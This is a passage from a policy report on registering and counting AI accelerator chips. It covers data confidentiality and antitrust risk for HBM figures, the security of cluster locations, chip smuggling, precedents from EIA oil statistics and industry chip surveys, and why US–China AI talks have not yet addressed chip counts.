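Confidential reporting reduces the risk that competitors or customers will learn a company's capacity, prices and orders, and BIS already handles sensitive details in licence applications. Industry totals are harder to publish safely because there are so few companies. A total for CoWoS, for example, would be little more than TSMC's own figure.

For HBM, a total would cover three suppliers, and each could subtract its own output. If the total was 100 units and SK hynix had made 50, it would know that Samsung and Micron had made 50 between them. Since Micron sometimes publishes its HBM revenue, SK hynix could then make a good estimate of Samsung's output.

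Such knowledge can help suppliers keep prices high. Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, both pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices in the United States. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had guidance, written for health care but also used by other industries, on when companies could safely share data. It called for figures at least three months old from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter of the total. Figures on HBM could not meet the last two conditions.

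An agency could reduce the risk by combining HBM with other memory, publishing ranges or delaying publication by a year, but each would also make the figures less useful to forecasters. For HBM, the case for reporting to governments in confidence is much stronger than the case for publication.

#### Security of sites

A list of every large cluster would help spies and saboteurs choose targets. Satellite images already show the biggest sites, and owners often announce them, so publishing their general location would add little risk. Disclosing smaller or shared sites would add more risk, as would a database of the exact position of every accelerator. A government could keep owners, serial numbers and addresses in separate databases, but a hacker might still obtain all three.

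#### Evasion and foreign companies

Determined smugglers will try to defeat any single method, so supporters of tracking want several. The Senate has also passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A whistleblower can expose copied serial numbers or a false customer that a database would record as genuine.

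American law reaches many foreign companies because it covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia. It still covers those chips once they are inside a foreign server. But the United States has no practical way to make Huawei report how many accelerators it produces, so an American registry could include nearly all of Nvidia's chips and still leave out most of China's own production.

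### Lessons from oil and chip statistics

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has collected confidential figures from competing companies for decades. Refiners, pipeline operators, importers and storage companies must report their oil stocks to it every week. It publishes national and regional totals on Wednesdays, usually for the previous Friday. A monthly survey covers more companies and lets the agency correct the weekly estimates. The EIA also publishes storage capacity, so readers can see how full the tanks are.

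The EIA sometimes publishes figures that come from only a few companies. It warns companies that answer its petroleum surveys that a knowledgeable reader may be able to work out one company's data from a published total. The United States has therefore accepted some loss of secrecy in exchange for better information about an important commodity. Congress gave the agency its powers after the oil crisis of the 1970s, but there has been no comparable emergency in the supply of accelerators.

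Oil stocks are easier to report than accelerator stocks in some ways. A barrel is a stable unit, while an accelerator's computing power can more than double from one generation to the next. Many companies hold oil, so a national total usually reveals little about any one of them. But accelerators have serial numbers and last for years, which makes them better suited than oil to a registry.

The chip industry has run voluntary reporting programmes of its own. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics collects sales figures from its member companies every month and publishes totals by region and product type. A second programme, Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics, published the industry's wafer capacity and the share in use every quarter until it ended in 2011, after several manufacturers had left. Chipmakers can evidently agree on how to measure capacity, but a voluntary survey needs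 the largest ones to keep taking part.

### Would talks on slowing AI count chips?

Calls to slow frontier AI grew in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation, but press accounts of his essay do not mention counting chips. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for a pause in advanced AI development. Her statement, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, gives no method for checking that companies had paused.

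The talks between the United States and China don't fill this gap. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September statements in which both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from their meeting included this. None of these commitments mentions chips or clusters.

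Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to go that far soon. They thought the two countries might agree to notify each other of incidents, but not on comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said even notification would require each government to first have its own system for companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold and probably technical staff.

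A limit on training would also require the United States and China to agree on a unit for hardware, declare their existing chips and let someone check the declarations. China would have to reveal Huawei's output and might have to account for smuggled Nvidia chips. The United States would have to report on private fleets that it does not currently count.

Rehman suggests that the Chip Security Act's optional record of exported chips could later help verify a treaty. The record could help find accelerators in third countries, but the law would not cover chips in the United States. Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept a count that left out their main competitor's domestic data centres.
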